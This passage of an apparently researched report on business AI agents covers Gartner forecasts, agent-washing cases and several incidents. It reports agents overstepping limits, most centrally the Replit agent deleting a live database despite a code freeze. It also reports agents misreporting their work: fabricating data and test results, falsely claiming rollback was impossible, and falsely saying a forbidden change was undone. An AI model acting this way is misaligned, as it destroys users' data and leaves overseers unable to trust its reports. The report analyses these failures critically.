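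The freelance results support this less strongly than "sixfold" suggests. Accepted projects rose from 6 to 38, but rejected ones fell only from 234 to 202, or about a seventh. Lower failure rates weaken the case for refusing an agent any particular job, but they don't by themselves reduce the total damage, because owners may also use the agent more. If an agent's rate of harmful mistakes halves and its owner gives it four times as many jobs, the owner should expect twice as many harmful mistakes.

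Sceptics also answer that progress has been fastest on work a program can check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study by Kirgis and colleagues, grants that agents now make progress on many research tasks where success is easy to verify, but argues that much of research isn't like that. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports on a checkable task. Volunteers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. The pilot was small and people were steering the models, but the gain was large on a task where speed is easy to measure.

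The newest models have also fallen short on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

These results are good evidence that open-ended work is still hard for agents, but weaker evidence that agents have improved at it slowly. Measuring the rate of improvement requires giving the same test to successive models, and the research tests are too new for that. Only the freelance index has a record over time, and its scores rose quickly even though its projects need human judges. This is partly because each project comes with a clear brief and all the necessary files. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the index and two similar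 tests are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean agents could replace a profession.

The distinction matters for permissions because when a program can check the result, a company can run the check on a test copy and let the agent's change through only if it passes. There is no such check for "Clean up the test records". If the shop had a program that could tell real customers like Ms Testa from dummy records, that program could have done the deleting, and the shop would not have needed the agent's judgement.

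## From June 2025: forecasts of cancelled projects and charges of agent washing

On 25 June 2025 the technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their "agentic AI" projects (those built around AI agents) by the end of 2027. It cited escalating costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. News sites were still quoting the figure in November 2026.

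Anushree Verma, the analyst who presented the forecast, described most agent projects as early experiments, "mostly driven by hype" and often misapplied. She thought the models of mid-2025 were too immature to reach complex business goals alone or to follow nuanced instructions over time. She also thought many of the jobs companies were giving to agents didn't need an agent.

### What Gartner disclosed

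Gartner published the forecast alongside a poll of 3,412 people who had attended a webinar in January 2025. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% had invested conservatively and 8% had invested nothing. The other 31% were waiting or unsure. The poll covered investment, so it can't be the source of the 40% figure. Webinar attendees are also probably keener on the subject than most people.

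In the announcement, Gartner doesn't explain how it arrived at the 40% or define a project or a cancellation. It may do both in a longer report available to its clients. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of companies selling agents were genuine, without naming them or giving its criteria. That is about one seller in 15 if "thousands" means 2,000, or about one in 38 if it means 5,000.

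On 26 August 2025 Gartner predicted that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. In June it had expected 33% by 2028. Gartner gave no reason for the change, and later in the same announcement it wrote "up to 40%" instead of "40%". It also told executives at software companies that they had three to six months to set their agent strategy or risk falling behind.

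Both forecasts can come true. If companies have 100 agent projects, start 200 more and cancel 40% of the total, they still have 180. A software supplier can also give a product an agent that few customers ever switch on. But readers could take opposite advice from the same firm within one summer, depending on which announcement they saw.

### Agent washing, and how a buyer could test for it

Gartner blamed part of the hype on "agent washing", in which companies sell ordinary chatbots or automation as AI agents. Robotic process automation, software that repeats a fixed sequence of clicks and keystrokes, is often relabelled this way. In August Gartner used the term more loosely, to mean mistakenly calling an assistant an agent when it depends on a person's input at each stage.

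A buyer can use a test copy of its own systems to check for agent washing. Suppose the shop with the test records is considering an "agent" that handles refunds.

- **Does it choose its own steps?** Give it two complaints that need different handling, such as a lost parcel and a double charge, without changing any settings in between. A fixed script will treat them alike or stop.
- **Does it act through tools?** Look in the order database afterwards. A chatbot will have written a good reply about the refund and left the record as it was.
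- **Does it recover from failure?** Give it an order number that doesn't exist, or disconnect the payment system for a minute. A good agent will look the customer up another way, or report that it couldn't finish.

A product is an agent if it chooses steps and uses tools. Recovering from errors is more a measure of quality, and many genuine agents have done it poorly. An agent should also stay within its permissions when it recovers, since no buyer wants one that gets past an error by finding somebody else's password.

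A product that fails this test may still be the right one to buy. Verma recommended agents for work that needs decisions, automation for routine processes and assistants for simple retrieval. Fixed automation is also easier to trust with delete permission, because a developer can read every step before it runs.

### Cases brought by the SEC and the FTC

A person hidden behind the product would also pass the refund test. American prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, say the shopping app Nate worked roughly this way. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) summarises the civil charges it brought against Nate's founder in April 2025. The SEC alleges that between 2019 and 2022 Saniger raised over $42 million and told investors that Nate's AI completed purchases without human involvement, when contract workers typed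 in many of the orders. Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI* quotes the parallel criminal indictment, which put the app's rate of automation at "effectively zero".

Four months earlier, the SEC had settled a case with similar alleged facts, treating it as negligence and imposing no fine, according to *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* by the law firm White & Case. The firm reads the criminal charges against Saniger as a sign that prosecutors are growing more confident in such cases.

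The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, sued Air AI in August 2025. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) describes a package of business coaching and software that cost $15,000 to $30,000, and licences to resell the technology that cost up to $100,000. Air AI mainly advertised a conversational product that would replace sales staff with "AI agents". The FTC called the software "glitchy" and alleged that an analytics tool in the package never appeared. It estimated that customers, many of them small businesses, had lost about $19 million.

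Air AI later agreed to settle. The FTC announced a judgment of $18 million but suspended most of it because the company and its owners could not pay. They owe $50,000, less than 0.3% of the estimated losses. The proposed order also bans them from selling business opportunities.

Perkins Coie's *FTC Files New “AI Washing” Case* counts the Air AI case as the third AI washing case the FTC had brought under the Trump administration. The case is only partly about agents, since many of the charges concern promised earnings and refunds. But the law firm DLA Piper (2025) highlighted the claims that the tool could work autonomously and spare buyers from hiring. Earlier that month, the firm had suggested that the FTC might pursue claims about agents next.

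The authorities alleged plain deception in both cases. Neither case would help a buyer whose agent is genuine but unreliable. Milder agent washing would be harder to prove because "agent" has no settled meaning. Lazzaro found in March 2025 that some companies used the word for fully autonomous systems and others for software that followed a set workflow.

### What customers reported in 2025

The market research firm CB Insights ran the March 2025 customer survey that Lazzaro reported. Nearly half of the roughly 40 respondents complained about reliability, the most common complaint. One customer said its agent produced hallucinations and half-processed information. Others had trouble with security or with connecting agents to their existing software, and CB Insights wrote that many customers saw "a gap between marketing and reality". With so few respondents, the share who complained about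 reliability could be off by about 15 percentage points even if CB Insights had picked the customers at random.

Gartner's larger surveys found similar doubts. Of 360 managers of business software it surveyed in May and June 2025, 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that needed no human oversight. IDM's *Governance Gaps Stall AI Agent Adoption* reports that 75% were piloting or deploying agents of some kind, so most of these companies apparently wanted agents that people supervised. According to Gartner, only 19% of the managers had high trust in their supplier's protection against hallucination, and 13% strongly agreed that they had the right rules and oversight to manage agents.

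In another Gartner survey that October, of 413 people, 45% of marketing technology leaders said that suppliers' agents had not delivered the promised business performance. But half of the respondents also said their own organisations lacked the technical systems and data to deploy agents. The disappointing results may therefore be due to the agents, the customers' own systems and data, or both.

### "95% of pilots fail"

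*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The report came from NANDA, a project at MIT that develops infrastructure for AI agents. The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed over 300 publicly announced projects. Fortune (2025) brought the report to a wide audience on 18 August, but said it drew on 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) says the story contributed to a fall in technology shares.

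The 95% figure seems to come from a chart of AI tools built for specific tasks. Of the organisations covered, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had implemented one successfully. Wiblin points out that 80% therefore never ran a pilot, and that a quarter of the organisations that ran one succeeded. In *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025), Wharton professor Kevin Werbach says he read the report several times without finding support for the headline. He called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report.

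Wiblin's arithmetic is right, but a quarter is no more reliable a figure than 5%. If the chart covers the 52 interviewed organisations, about ten had run a pilot and about three of those had succeeded. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

The standard for success was also high and inconsistent. In the text under the chart, success means that users or executives had noticed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that saved a little money could count as a failure. In the appendix, it means deployment after the pilot with measurable results, and Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that six months may have been too short for those results to appear.

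Even a perfect version of this study would provide little evidence against agents. It criticized most business AI tools for being static, meaning that they forget what users tell them and repeat their mistakes. As a remedy, it recommended agents with lasting memory, along with technical frameworks including NANDA's own. Wiblin notes that all four people listed on the report work on agent technology and that the report doesn't disclose this as a conflict of interest.

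Press coverage also changed the meaning of the diagnosis. Fortune (2025) described the report's "learning gap" as people and organisations not knowing how to use the tools, whereas Challapally and colleagues meant mainly that the tools didn't learn. Users they asked ranked unwillingness to adopt new tools as the main barrier to spreading pilots, but worries about the quality of the models' output came second.

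Other surveys that year gave much more positive results. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) contrasts NANDA's 95% with an October report from Wharton in which 75% of businesses already saw a positive return. Wharton would count a company with one modest, profitable tool as a success, while NANDA could easily count it as a failure. VentureBeat reported that G2, a software marketplace with an interest in the result, surveyed more than 1,300 business buyers and found that 57% of companies had agents in production.

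### The forecast in late 2026

Gartner has not revised its forecast that 40% of projects would be cancelled. The business site DIGITAL X (2026) reported that an analyst from Gartner's Japanese branch repeated the figure at a conference on 26 August 2026. By then agents could handle far longer tasks than in June 2025, when Verma had blamed the models' immaturity. Either Gartner thinks better models have made little difference to cancellations, or it has not recalculated.

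Gartner has since forecast that by 2028, 70% of businesses will give up agent systems that a supplier's own engineers built for them on site. The Ukrainian magazine Kompyuternoye Obozreniye attributes this to rapidly rising costs and companies' inability to develop the systems themselves once the contract ends, which could lead a business to give up even an agent that works perfectly.

Gartner's other results from autumn 2026 cover AI in general rather than agents specifically. *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully* (Kitson, 2026) describes a survey of 1,303 people in which 22% of organisations had either spread AI across several business units or put AI first in how they work. Gartner found that about 11% did not know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025, so some companies would struggle to tell whether their costs were escalating.

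News sites differed in how they reported a finding that Gartner presented in October at its human resources conference in Orlando. According to Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, 3% of organisations are reaching their goals for productivity and savings. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) reports that 3% are getting any savings from productivity. The second version is much harsher, because an organisation that aimed to save 20% and saved 10% would miss its goal but still be better off. That may partly explain why 85% planned to spend more.

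In November Gartner (2026) added two AI risks to its list of the top five emerging risks for businesses: miscalculating an AI strategy and losing ground to competitors because of AI. Executives therefore now worry about moving both too fast and too slowly.

Fewer figures cover agents specifically. Late in 2025, 64% of technology executives told Gartner that they planned to deploy agents within two years. In Gartner's 2026 survey of chief information officers, 17% of organisations had deployed them, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). The low figure is more consistent with a slow start than with a wave of cancellations, since companies can't cancel projects they haven't begun. It is also far below G2's 57% from a year earlier, though differences in who answered and in what counts as deployment probably explain much of the gap.

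Abandonment surveys vary just as widely. According to Fortune, S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. The S&P figure, as Fortune words it, is a share of pilots, while Hale's is a share of firms, so a firm that dropped one project out of twenty counts towards Hale's total as much as a firm that dropped them all.

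### Why the forecast is hard to score

The forecast's deadline is still a year away, and even then people may disagree about whether it was right, because they may count cancelled projects differently. Suppose a company has started 20 projects that somebody called agentic. Eight are still running. Five were one-month trials that the company didn't continue. Three were chatbots sold as agents, which it cancelled. It replaced two agents with newer ones that do the same job, and switched two off for good.

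| What counts | Projects | Cancelled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Leave out one-month trials | 15 | 7 | 47% |
| Leave out mislabelled chatbots too | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| Also treat a replaced agent as continuing | 12 | 2 | 17% |

Gartner's forecast comes true for this company under the top two rules but not under the other two. Gartner seems to count trials, since it describes most projects as early experiments. It also estimates that there are 130 real sellers, which suggests that many "agentic" projects don't involve real agents. Agent washing could therefore make the forecast come true even if no real agent failed.

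Gartner's forecast also gives no usual cancellation rate for comparison, so it doesn't show whether 40% is bad. Companies cancel ordinary software projects too, and they run trials so that they can drop what doesn't work. A 40% rate would be a modest increase if companies cancel 30% of similar projects without agents, but an improvement if they usually cancel 50% of early experiments.

### Cost, value or unreliability

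Gartner's three causes do not include unreliability, though critics tend to cite the forecast as evidence that agents don't work. The closest cause is inadequate risk controls, which some coverage left out. The Cyprus Mail, for example, mentioned only costs and unclear value.

Unreliability can also be the underlying reason for a cancellation attributed to one of the other causes. Suppose an agent costs $500 a month and handles 1,000 refund requests, each of which would take an employee four minutes at $30 an hour. If the agent needs no supervision, it replaces $2,000 of work and saves $1,500. If staff have to spend three minutes checking each refund, it replaces only $500 of work and saves nothing. The company would probably record the reason for cancelling as "unclear value", even though the agent would have saved money if staff could have trusted its refunds.

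Conversely, an agent may do its work correctly but cost more than the work is worth, or do something that a simple script could do for almost nothing. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall*, says the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that companies spent 2.5 times their initial AI budgets in 2025. If so, overruns were common, but total business spending on AI kept rising, so many companies evidently paid the extra and continued.

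In a 2026 survey by Jitterbit, which sells automation software, about four in ten of the businesses still working towards automating whole processes named security as a challenge, while fewer than 15% named budget. This suggests that money isn't the main obstacle, but businesses that ran out of money may have already dropped out of this group.

A better survey would ask companies that had cancelled an agent whether they would have kept it, at the same price, if it had made no mistakes. Their answers would help separate cancellations caused by unreliability from those caused by cost or lack of use. The survey would still miss companies that keep an unreliable agent because they haven't noticed its mistakes.

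## July 2025: the Replit agent deletes a production database

About three weeks after Gartner warned of inadequate risk controls, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building. Replit is an online service where people create software by describing what they want, a practice called vibe coding. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was posting about the project on X, so thousands of people could follow the deletion and the argument after it.

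### Nine days of vibe coding

Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Lemkin had set out to build a working app in 30 days. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. The Stack reports that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) lists his posts in order. On 12 July he was pleased to have built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan, and he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. Gil writes that by the fourth day the agent was already overwriting parts of the app on its own to fix bugs.

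Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code. When he returned to the project, the records were gone. On Friday 18 July he posted that Replit had deleted the entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown". Reports place this on the eighth or ninth day, depending on the start date used. SaaStr says the work had taken more than 100 hours by then.

On 19 July Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback had restored the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. He went back to work, and on 20 July he tried to impose another freeze, which the agent broke within seconds.

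Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly the same day, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and writing that it "should never be possible". He had already contacted Lemkin on the Friday morning, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, and he promised a refund and a postmortem. Two days later Lemkin said he would keep using the app. In a post that SFist reproduces, he also warned other users to understand completely what data their agents can touch, "because they will touch it".

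### Facts and the agent's account of them

Many of the best-known details come from messages the agent generated when Lemkin asked it what had happened. The Tom's Hardware article *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes these messages at length.

| Detail | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted data from the production database | Lemkin's posts, confirmed by Masad |
| Development and live use shared one database | SaaStr and Replit |
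| A rollback restored the data | Lemkin's posts and Replit |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Lemkin's posts, without his full prompts |
| The agent wiped records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The agent's message; SaaStr later gave the same figures |
| The agent acted after its queries came back empty | The agent's messages |
| The agent "panicked" | The agent's messages |
| The agent destroyed "months of work" | The agent's message |

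The last claim is hard to reconcile with a nine-day project, unless somebody had spent months gathering the contacts. The agent's claim that it panicked is no better supported. When asked why it did something, a language model writes a plausible explanation that may not match the actual cause. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025), a paper on failures in AI-driven software engineering, warns that such human-sounding statements can mislead.

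The empty query results matter more because they bear on the cause. Either the queries were correct and the records had disappeared before the agent ran its destructive command, or the queries were faulty and the agent misread an intact database. Masad confirmed in his post that the agent deleted the data, but he didn't say which of these happened.

Lemkin said in a video that he had told the agent eleven times, in capitals, "not to do this", but it is unclear what "this" referred to. The Register reports the remark alongside his complaint about invented records, whereas SaaStr says the eleven warnings were about the freeze.

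### One database, and a freeze made of words

A code freeze is a period when nobody on a software team may change the program, often just before a release. Teams can enforce one by locking the shared code. Lemkin could only declare his by telling the agent in the conversation. The agent kept its permission to write to the database, so the destructive command still worked.

The agent reached live data because Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and real use. SaaStr concedes that its team never imagined that the two shared a database. Other users had noticed. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a thread on Replit's forum, someone with a live app asked how to keep the next update from overwriting its data and was told that two separate databases would be ideal but that Replit didn't directly allow them.

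Locking the codebase alone would not have protected the records, because they were stored separately in a database. Lemkin needed the agent either to have no write access to that database during the freeze or to work on a copy of it.

### What Replit changed

Masad announced most of the changes within days:

- Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the feature as a beta, and SaaStr reported that existing apps would move over without any work by their owners.
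- Staging environments, which are full rehearsal copies of an app, were in preparation.
- Users would get a planning mode, in which they could discuss the project with the agent while it changed nothing.
- Backups and rollback would improve, although one-click restoration of a whole project already existed.
- The agent would be able to read Replit's own documentation. Replit (2025) listed this as done on 1 August, together with a redesigned screen that made the two kinds of database easier to tell apart.

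The first change deals directly with the deletion. According to Replit's current documentation, the database address in the agent's sessions points to the development copy, and the published app gets a separate address for the live database. The planning mode is closer to what Lemkin had wanted from a freeze, though SaaStr doubted that it would enforce one.

In September, two months after reducing what its agent could reach by default, Replit let users choose how independently the agent works, from "Low", where it only carries out a list of tasks, to "Max", where it plans entirely on its own. The added autonomy fits reasonably well with the reduced access, since an agent confined to a test copy can do less harm when nobody is watching.

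Separating the development database from the live one only partly protects real data. Publishing an update can still change the structure of the live database, and a change that worked on a few dummy records may damage real ones. A company that uses an agent to repair or migrate its production system has to give the agent access to that system.

### Blaming the agent, the platform and the user

Lemkin asked how anyone could use Replit in production "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, said in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* that generative AI from any company was an unreliable programming partner and not yet fit for real enterprise work. SaaStr concluded that agents should be kept out of production unless a person had given explicit, temporary authorisation.

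Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that software development should never depend on AI guardrails alone, and that organisations already had familiar controls they could enforce. His view puts the fault in the design. Replit had invited the criticism by advertising itself as the safest place for vibe coding and promoting the service to people with no coding skills, who are the least likely to ask which database their agent is connected to.

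The Stack was hardest on Lemkin, and called the incident a storm "in a vibe-coded teacup". It said that he had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" was arguably too grand a word for a quickly made pet project. He had also accepted the agent's claim about rollback, although Replit's quick-start guide said that a rollback reverses database changes.

The complaint about rollback is fair, and Lemkin more or less accepted it. He told Fortune that the same things would have happened if he had known better, but that he would have challenged the agent's statement instead of relying on it. But blaming the user is a weak explanation of the deletion. He could have built the app around a second database from another supplier, but Replit had put him on a single database by default, and Masad conceded that the platform should have made the accident impossible.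 *Rethinking Autonomy* spreads the responsibility across the AI's judgement, human-led processes, architecture and governance, which is probably right but doesn't establish what to fix first.

Many developers were already wary of AI tools. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers* cites a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In the survey, 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools, and 46% did not trust their accuracy.

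### Marcus's argument from mimicry

In an August 2025 essay, Marcus argued that agents disappoint because language models work by mimicry and lack what he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had called "deep understanding". The models reproduce the words people use while doing a task, often in the right context, but "have no concept of what it means to delete a database". They blunder when they imitate the wrong thing, and a task with many steps gives them many chances to do so. Marcus expected agents to save enormous amounts of time eventually, but he doubted that language models could be their foundation. He wanted research money to go to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, and to systems with a detailed model of the world.

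The lack of separation between test and live databases explains much of the Replit case, whether or not the agent understood deletion. Developers often wipe and rebuild a test database, and an agent working in development could reasonably do the same. On Replit, that routine command would have destroyed live records. Even an agent that fully understood deletion could have run it, thinking it was working on a test copy. Lemkin knows what deletion means, and he had also assumed that the databases were separate. Mitchell, the Hugging Face researcher, also understood the command that wiped out her work.

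But a shared database doesn't explain why the agent ran anything after it was told to change nothing. The Replit deletion took both a bad choice and the access to carry it out, and access to production doesn't lead to disaster by itself. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team whose coding agents ran without approvals and could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables there, but both were temporary tables that the developer had just created and meant to rebuild, so nobody lost anything. This is one anonymised anecdote, but it describes agents that had the same dangerous access and chose the right target.

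Mimicry might explain the agent's bad choice, but the explanation is hard to test. Marcus writes that sometimes mimicry works and sometimes it doesn't, which is compatible with almost any record of successes and failures. His stronger claim, that language models won't provide the basis for reliable agents, is easier to test. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons is evidence against that claim but doesn't refute it, because an agent that can finish much longer tasks can still, on rare occasions, delete the wrong thing.

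Rare failures matter on a large platform. If an agent ignored a freeze in only one session in 10,000, a service with a million such sessions would still see 100 violations. A better model would lower that number, but a database account without write permission would stop the agent from deleting live records in all 100. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) finds that in this case and two deletions from 2026, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data survived because of a layer the agent could not reach. It also notes that people choosing a database have had no measurements of how much that choice matters compared with the choice of model. For agents that build software on a test copy, a lack of separation from production better explains the failure, and separation is the better remedy. Marcus's doubts have more force for agents that must work on production, where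 someone has to rely on their judgement.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

Another agent destroyed a user's files within days of the Replit deletion, and separate databases would not have helped. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the event to 21 July. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, and asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) follows Gupta's own analysis of what went wrong:

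1. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed to create a new one and move the files there.
2. Its command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded.
3. When the destination of a Windows "move" command doesn't exist, the command renames the file instead. The first file therefore took the name of the missing folder.
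4. Each later file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last remained.

Gupta hadn't forbidden any of the agent's actions. The agent had the right folder, a sensible plan and the permissions the job required, but it didn't check whether its first command had worked. A check such as listing the folder's contents would have shown that the new folder wasn't there and prevented the loss. The case is a clear example of errors that depend on one another, because a single unnoticed failure made every later step destructive. It also fits Marcus's description better than the Replit case does, since the agent's text described a folder that didn't exist.

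The agent's account is unreliable here too. ITPro quotes it as saying the files had gone "to an unknown location", but according to Gupta's analysis, it had overwritten nearly all of them. Unlike Lemkin, Gupta had no way to roll back the changes.

### Why this case became the standard citation

Researchers cite the Replit case far more often than Gupta's, even though Gupta's loss was permanent and Lemkin's was not. The Replit case had dated posts, screenshots and precise numbers, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the main fact. The agent also disobeyed an instruction, deleted a database, invented data and made a false statement about recovery, so researchers with quite different concerns can cite the case.

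*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records, opens with the Replit deletion as an example of real data loss, in contrast to an attack that researchers had only demonstrated. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes the deletion as a destructive action without consent, which a suitable record of tool calls and authorisations could have identified as a violation. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) uses it to show how an insurer might reconstruct a loss, and requires logs, database states and backups rather than the agent's account of events.

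Most citations don't rest on those logs. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) reconstructs the incident from public reporting, using placeholder times and marking the model's reasoning as opaque. It draws on a record from the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on AI policy. One entry in that monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, has AI-generated text and refers to "permanent data loss", although the user recovered the data. California Insider and Digital Watch also wrote as if no rollback had been possible.

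## From July 2025: agents that misreport what they did

In July 2025, before the Replit agent deleted his database, Jason Lemkin wrote that it "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports", and that it was lying about a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of code. According to The Register, it also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. After the deletion, the agent wrongly claimed that he couldn't restore the data.

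False reports are a separate reason not to give agents permissions, because people can delegate to somebody who makes mistakes as long as that person admits them. If an agent fails at 5 jobs in 100 and reports each failure, its owner has to redo only those five. If it reports all 100 as finished, the owner has to check all 100 to find the five failures, which may take as long as doing the work.

### Four kinds of false account

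An agent's account of its work can be false in several ways, and each calls for a different check.

| What goes wrong | Example from the shop with the test records | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent claims that unfinished work is done | It deletes 40 of 60 dummy customers and reports that all are gone | Counting the records |
| The agent fabricates evidence | It reports that the login tests passed, but never ran them | The log of its commands |
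| The agent fails to notice damage | It deletes Ms Testa's account and reports a successful clean-up | Comparing the database with a backup |
| The agent invents a reason afterwards | Asked why it deleted her account, it replies that it was in a hurry | Usually nothing in the record |

Lemkin called the agent's reports lies, but distinguishing a lie from an error requires evidence of what the agent had seen. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, gives its judge the full log of each coding run. If every test the agent could see passed but a hidden test later fails, the run counts as an ordinary error. It counts as deception only if the log shows that the agent knew of a failure, unfinished work or a skipped check, and contradicted this in its final report.

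Judging an agent by its actions alone can make it seem more dishonest than it was. *Truthgate* (2026) describes 36 runs of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on coding tasks that were impossible because an added test contradicted the existing ones. In nine runs the agent's actions looked like a false claim of success, but each time it had edited the contradictory test and disclosed this in its report. The model never hid a failure, although with so few runs the true rate of hidden failures could be as high as about 8%.

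### "I panicked"

A log can confirm that the Replit agent ran destructive commands, but not that it "panicked", the explanation that Tom's Hardware quotes.

A model answers "why did you do that?" by continuing the prompt, which now includes the earlier conversation, the tool calls and an angry question. It has no record of what caused the earlier command beyond any text it wrote at the time. People who have just wrecked something often say that they panicked, so the model is likely to write that it panicked, whatever the real cause was.

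AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* shows ChatGPT apologising for advice it never gave and inventing reasons for it. In a new conversation, the blog's writer accused ChatGPT of having recommended a giraffe as chief executive of a startup. ChatGPT apologised and said it had given too much weight to "charisma, universal appeal, and a commanding physical presence". It did the same when accused, more believably, of giving bad advice about when to plant radishes.

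How people question an agent also affects its answers. In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke suspects that Lemkin routinely pressed the agent about its mistakes until it admitted to making everything up. Goedecke warns that this makes further mistakes more likely, because the model continues the conversation as an incompetent assistant would. He offers no test of this, but it is consistent with the experiments in which planted errors lowered models' accuracy on later turns.

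A model can also admit its biases fluently and still have poor judgement. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six leading models guess the ages of writers, then told them the real ages and asked them to explain their reasoning. One model referred to stereotypes in 68 of 114 cases, far more than any other, and its guesses were also the most influenced by stereotypes. The study concludes that such explanations are better read as "a genre of plausible text generation" than as a record of how the model reached its judgement.

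Healthy people also often give reasons for their choices that don't match how they made them, according to a 1977 review by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson cited in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026). If an employee said "I panicked", an investigator would therefore look for other evidence. With a model, the investigator can also supply the same record and ask the same question several times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model's explanations can vary between runs on identical input. If the model answers that it panicked in one run and that it misread a query in the next, neither answer is much use as evidence.

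Journalists have become more sceptical of such confessions since the Replit case. When another agent wrote a long confession after a deletion in 2026, Gizmodo objected in *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* that a chatbot "can't actually confess to anything" and that nobody should expect it to assign blame accurately.

An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead if it points to something checkable. In one recorded session, an agent claimed to have fixed a database setup fault, but the user got the same errors. When challenged, the agent re-examined its code and found that the code discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment. Anyone could confirm this by reading the code.

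### Damage that agents don't notice

In April 2026, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gave the first systematic count of how agents react after damaging or leaking people's files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them complaints on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They analysed the impact of the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among reports where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and lied about it in 11%.

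The 11% includes fake test results and invented recovery steps, so it mixes fabrication with other false statements. *DecepEval* tested what each agent knew, but Zhong and colleagues do not describe such a test, so the figure is best read as the share of false accounts, not of deliberate lies. A coding agent first labelled most of the reports, and the researchers then reviewed its labels. Damage is also more likely to be reported publicly if somebody noticed it. Users noticed at once in 83% of the cases where this was known, probably a much higher rate than for all damage.

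*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and gave no warning. The expense went unnoticed for six months, until the developer got a bill for $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. The study confirmed 547 safety failures from GitHub complaints and found that deception was among the most common kinds. In one case, an agent changed a file it was forbidden to change, then falsely reported that it had undone the change.

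Agents often miss damage because a command's output doesn't list everything it changed. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that shows an agent these changes and lets it undo them. Agents spotted and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. This suggests that better information would prevent many of the false reports in the 68% group, even without making the models more honest. In the other three tasks, the changes looked like part of the job, so the agents left them for the user to catch.

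### False reports in ordinary coding sessions

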